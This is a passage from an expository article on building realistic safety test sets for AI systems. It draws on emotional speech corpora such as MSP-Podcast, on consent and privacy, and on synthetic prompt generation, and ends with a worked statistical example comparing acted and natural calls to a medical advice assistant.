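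Selection affects acted recordings too. *EmoDB 2.0* (Burkhardt, Schrüfer and colleagues, 2025) restored 281 clips to a Berlin collection of about 817 recordings by ten actors, used in more than 3,000 studies. The original release included only clips whose emotion at least 80% of listeners had recognized, which removed almost half of the sad clips and hardly any of the angry ones. Averaged across emotions, a classifier trained on the original release correctly identified 89% of clear clips and 83% of all clips. Training on all clips raised these figures to 95% and 90%.

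Listeners also tended to find the ambiguous Berlin clips less natural (the correlation between agreement and naturalness was about 0.82). Filtering out ambiguous clips may therefore remove some bad acting from an acted test set, whereas in a natural one it removes things people actually said.

### A fixed sentence in an improvised scene

Better staging can remove some of the faults of acted recordings. *Recording audio-visual emotional databases from actors* argues that the main problem may be the ad hoc methods researchers use to elicit emotion, rather than the use of actors. For example, an actor who is asked to read an isolated sentence in an angry voice has no other person to direct the anger at.

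TIB's *MSP-IMPROV*, a catalog entry from a German library, describes six sessions, each with a male and a female actor. The dataset's designers wrote four scenarios for each of 15 target sentences, meant to produce a happy, angry, sad or neutral response. The actors improvised each scene and said the target sentence as part of the conversation, so researchers could compare the same words in four emotions without having anyone read them aloud.

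The company with the advice line could do this with a sentence such as "I wanted to ask about my tablets". One caller might need a routine refill, another might be furious with a pharmacist, and a third might be planning an overdose. If the assistant treats all three alike, the wording can't be the reason.

Improvising scenes around target sentences produces little controlled speech for the effort. According to VoxKitchen's developer guide *MSP-IMPROV*, the corpus has 12 actors and 8,438 speaking turns, but only 652 of those turns (8%) are target sentences from the improvised scenes. Improvising avoids the intonation of reading aloud, which is one suspected cause of actors' livelier pitch. But the actors are still performing, usually one emotion at a time.

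### Podcasts selected by software

MSP-Podcast takes the opposite approach, starting with speech that already exists. *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* (Busso, Lotfian and colleagues, 2025) describes its final version, which took ten years to make. It has 409 hours of speech in 267,905 speaking turns, from 6,007 podcasts and at least 3,641 speakers.

The researchers chose podcasts with suitable licenses, used software to cut them into turns of 2.75 to 11 seconds, and filtered out turns with music, noise or more than one speaker. Most of the millions of remaining turns were probably neutral, so the researchers used emotion recognition models to rank them by how likely they were to contain particular emotions. A person checked the selected turns, and at least five others labeled each one.

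Labeling took much of the effort. The researchers first paid online workers to label the data, but in 2021 they noticed that workers, probably including bots, were taking jobs instantly and returning random answers. They removed 430 workers and 44,968 annotations. Student employees then took over, usually 14 to 20 at a time. They received weekly feedback, and those whose labels disagreed too often with the others' got extra training. The median number of turns finished per week rose from 403 in 2020 to 1,588 in 2024. The final corpus has about 1.45 million annotations.

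The ranking can bias the corpus towards acted-sounding emotion, because some of the models were trained on actors' speech from CREMA-D, IEMOCAP and MSP-IMPROV. Such a model may rank podcast clips higher when people sound angry in the way actors do, and rank a cold, quiet complaint so low that it never reaches the labelers. Careful labeling can't correct that omission. Busso and colleagues tried to reduce this bias by using more than 48 criteria from models with different designs and training data, including written text.

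They also made a test set without the ranking step, by labeling every usable turn from 117 podcasts. The table compares it with their main test set.

| Measure | With ranking (Test 1) | Without ranking (Test 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking turns | 46,294 | 14,822 |
| Neutral | 26.9% | 45.8% |
| Angry | 15.1% | 3.6% |
| Afraid | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Labelers' agreement beyond chance (0 to 1) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
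| Best model's macro F1 | 29.7% | 20.6% |

The ranked set had four times as much anger as the unranked set but no more fear, so the software may not have helped much to find frightened speakers, whom a safety tester might most want to hear. The lower score without ranking cannot be attributed to retrieval bias alone, because macro F1 also depends on the share of each emotion. Researchers could test whether the software favored theatrical anger by asking listeners to rate the intensity of angry clips from both sets.

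Even Test 2 isn't a random sample of conversation, because the researchers looked for podcasts on emotional subjects. The filters also exclude turns with fewer than five words and clips with profanity, so a test set built this way would leave out a caller who swears or who says only "please help me".

Busso and colleagues kept every individual label and the 18% of turns on which labelers reached no agreement, but researchers who use the corpus often discard those turns. *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes* (2026) uses an earlier version of the corpus and leaves out clips labeled "Other" or "Mixed", although it studies ratings such as arousal, which don't require agreement on a single emotion.

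Short clips also lose context. *MSP-Conversation* (Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 70 hours of conversation with continuous emotion ratings, so researchers can follow how a feeling develops. *Monologue versus Conversation* (2022) reports that people labeled emotions in MSP-Podcast more consistently when the speaker was in a conversation, and that conversations also produced more robust models.

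### Privacy and consent

A license to copy a podcast doesn't mean the speaker consented to having strangers label their emotions. Busso and colleagues chose public-domain recordings and ones with Creative Commons licenses that had few restrictions, and they identified speakers by number instead of name. But the original podcasts are public, so the numbers provide limited protection. The researchers later couldn't confirm the licenses for 40 podcasts because the recordings had disappeared from the web, but the corpus still contains 424 turns from those podcasts.

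*SwissGPC v1.0* (2025), a collection of Swiss German podcasts, provides links and download software instead of audio because of licensing concerns. If a publisher deletes an episode, later users can't download it from that link, so two research groups may test on different recordings.

Sharing only transcripts would not make the speakers anonymous either. *SPARC* (2026) is a dataset for recognizing people from transcripts of their speech, and some of its material comes from the podcasts used to build MSP-Podcast. Disguising the voice leaves the words unchanged and can alter the pitch and voice quality that a test of emotion depends on.

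Calls to a medical advice line are far more sensitive than podcasts. The company could ask for permission after the call, once the caller is safe, and let callers withdraw it later. It could keep the recordings on its own computers, limit who may listen, delete them on a fixed date and publish only counts. Outside testers could send their grading software to the company instead of receiving the calls.

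The timing of the request also affects accuracy. People who know in advance that someone will study their conversation may say less, as some of WildChat's users may have done. If the company asks afterwards, people have already spoken freely, but those with the most painful calls may refuse.

### NodeSyn and more realistic synthetic prompts

Synthetic data avoids most of these privacy problems, and developers are trying to make it more realistic. Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NodeSyn*, present a method developed at Google that has three steps:

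1. A language model divides a subject such as self-harm into categories and topics, which experts review. A second model, trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds a more detailed level.
2. A model searches for published documents about these topics and notes which countries and social groups they mention.
3. A model combines the topics, groups and intended uses into test questions.

The researchers compared these questions with existing human-written ones on four unnamed models. For medical advice, an answer failed if it included neither a warning nor a statement of the model's role. For self-harm, an answer failed if a grading model rated it harmful or risky.

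| Model | Medical, human-written | Medical, NodeSyn | Self-harm, human-written | Self-harm, NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20.3% | 26.7% | 15.9% | 25.5% |
| B | 31.8% | 32.3% | 8.9% | 15.9% |
| C | 17.5% | 31.3% | 1.9% | 9.9% |
| D | 24.9% | 28.8% | 4.8% | 14.6% |

Rashid and colleagues treat a higher failure rate as a sign of a better test, but a set of extremely strange questions could also make models fail. None of the comparisons measures how often the models fail when people ask their own questions.

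Comparing synthetic questions with human-written ones gives a rough idea of how realistic they are, and the results are mixed. On medical advice, the average failure rate was 23.6% for human-written questions, 29.8% for NodeSyn's, and 6.5% for simple synthetic questions made without NodeSyn's extra steps. On self-harm, the rate for simple questions (5.1%) was closer to the human-written rate (7.9%) than NodeSyn's was (16.5%). The four models ranked in the same order on NodeSyn's and human-written questions about self-harm, but on medical advice, Model C had the lowest failure rate on human-written questions and the second highest on NodeSyn's.

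Some of the extra failures may also be less serious than they seem. Most of the failures on medical advice came from questions about malpractice liability and emergency protocols, but a lawyer asking about liability has little need for a warning that the model isn't a doctor. People who checked 700 of the questions, answers and automatic grades found errors in 8.6%, which is close to Model C's failure rate on self-harm.

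NodeSyn records the topic, country and group behind each question. Testers could use those records to compare the questions with a small natural sample and reweight the questions to match it.

### Steps for a safety test set

Experience with speech suggests the following procedure. Each step can fail, but testers who look for signs of failure can usually find them.

1. Name the population of use. For the advice line, this might be every call from an adult in distress over the next six months. The description will become outdated if the service attracts new users, which testers can see when more and more logged calls fit none of the expected types.

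2. Obtain a natural sample with consent. Testers should draw it at random, because software that searches for distress may find only the callers who sound like its training data. If callers who refuse differ from those who agree, the two groups' calls may also differ in length, time of day or outcome, which the company can check without listening to them.

3. Record how each staged item was made. The record should say who wrote the words, who or what spoke them, what instructions the performer received and which attempts the testers rejected. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets and found that they tended to overlook the context, the type of interaction and the particular user. If another team follows the record and gets a very different failure rate, the record has probably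 left out something important.

4. Cover mild and mixed emotion. Actors may perform "slightly worried" almost as strongly as "terrified". Raters who don't know the instructions can score the intensity of staged and natural items, and a large difference between the two distributions means the actors need new directions.

5. Keep the context and the ambiguous items. Testers should store whole conversations and every grader's judgment, and give the failure rate with and without disputed items. If the number of items falls between collection and scoring without an explanation, someone has probably removed difficult cases.

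6. Split by speaker or author. Nobody whose speech or writing helped to develop the system should appear in its test, and neither should rewordings of the same prompt. Steidl and colleagues were stricter and used different schools. Mistakes are easy to make, and Busso and colleagues warn that unidentified speakers in their training data may also appear in their tests. An unusually low failure rate on items that closely resemble the development data is a warning sign.

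7. Score a paired validation sample. This is a small set of natural inputs that testers score in the same way as the staged set, to see how far the staged result carries over. Graders should not know which items are staged. The comparison measures the total gap, but not its cause if the sets differ in other ways. In the deepfake tests by Mahapatra and colleagues, for example, fakes made from acted speech averaged about three seconds and those from spontaneous speech about six. If the gap shrinks when testers compare only items of similar length and subject, staging was not the whole reason for it.

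8. Reweight the staged results to match the shares of each type in use. This fails when staged items of a given type are easier or harder than natural ones, or when a few items receive enormous weights. In the first case, the reweighted rate may still differ from the rate in the natural sample. In the second, removing a single item can change the result noticeably.

9. Report which prediction the test supports: that a failure can happen, how often it happens, which system fails more, or which kinds of failure occur. A percentage without a named population is a sign that the testers have skipped this step.

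### A worked example with actors and real callers

Suppose actors playing distressed callers make 1,000 calls to the advice line. The assistant should transfer every one to a human, but it fails to transfer 40. The company also has 300 natural recordings of distressed callers who gave consent. It plays each recording to the assistant up to the point where a nurse would have taken over, and the assistant fails to transfer 36. The 95% intervals below use standard methods and assume that the calls are independent.

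| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses on acted calls | 4.0% | 3.0% to 5.4% | How often the assistant misses calls like those the actors made |
| Misses on natural calls | 12.0% | 8.8% to 16.2% | How often it misses distressed callers like those who consented |
| Natural rate minus acted rate | 8.0 points | 4.5 to 12.3 points | The acted test makes the assistant look safer than it is |
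| Natural rate divided by acted rate | 3.0 | 1.9 to 4.6 | The real rate is roughly two to five times the acted one |

If the company had only the acted calls, it might report a miss rate of at most 5.4%. The smaller natural sample gives a wider interval, but for the right population. Adding 10,000 more acted calls would make the acted estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 12%.

The company can now look for the cause by dividing the calls into open and masked distress.

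| Type of call | Misses on acted calls | Misses on natural calls |
|---|---|---|
| Open distress | 27 of 900 (3.0%) | 4 of 120 (3.3%) |
| Masked distress | 13 of 100 (13.0%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |

In the natural sample, 40% of callers were open about their distress and 60% masked it. Reweighting the acted results to these shares gives 0.4 × 3.0% + 0.6 × 13.0%, or 9.0%. The wrong shares in the acted set therefore account for about five of the eight points.

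The other three points could arise because the actors are worse than real callers at hiding distress, or they could be chance. The 95% interval for the remaining gap is about −2 to 8 points. If the true miss rates for masked calls were 13.0% and 17.8%, the company would need roughly 900 acted and 900 natural masked calls for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until it has them, it should use the natural rate of 12% and not assume that reweighting has solved the problem.

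The intervals are too narrow if the same people made many of the calls. Suppose 20 actors made 50 calls each, and results from the same actor's calls have a correlation of 0.05. The 1,000 calls then provide about as much information as 290 independent ones, and the interval for the acted rate widens to between 2.3% and 6.9%. This wider interval is still below the one for natural calls, so the main conclusion still holds.

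Refusals to take part could matter more. If half of the callers refused, and the assistant misses 12% of the calls from those who agreed and 20% from those who refused, its real miss rate is 16%. Collecting more calls from people who consent would not correct the 12% estimate. The company could report a range of miss rates under different assumptions about the callers who refused, and check whether its decision to launch would change.

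The company should also not multiply every future acted result by three, because the ratio could change with a new version of the assistant. The new version might handle masked distress much better, or respond to a tremor that only actors put in their voices. To compare the old and new versions, the company should play the same 300 natural recordings to both and count the calls that only one of them misses.
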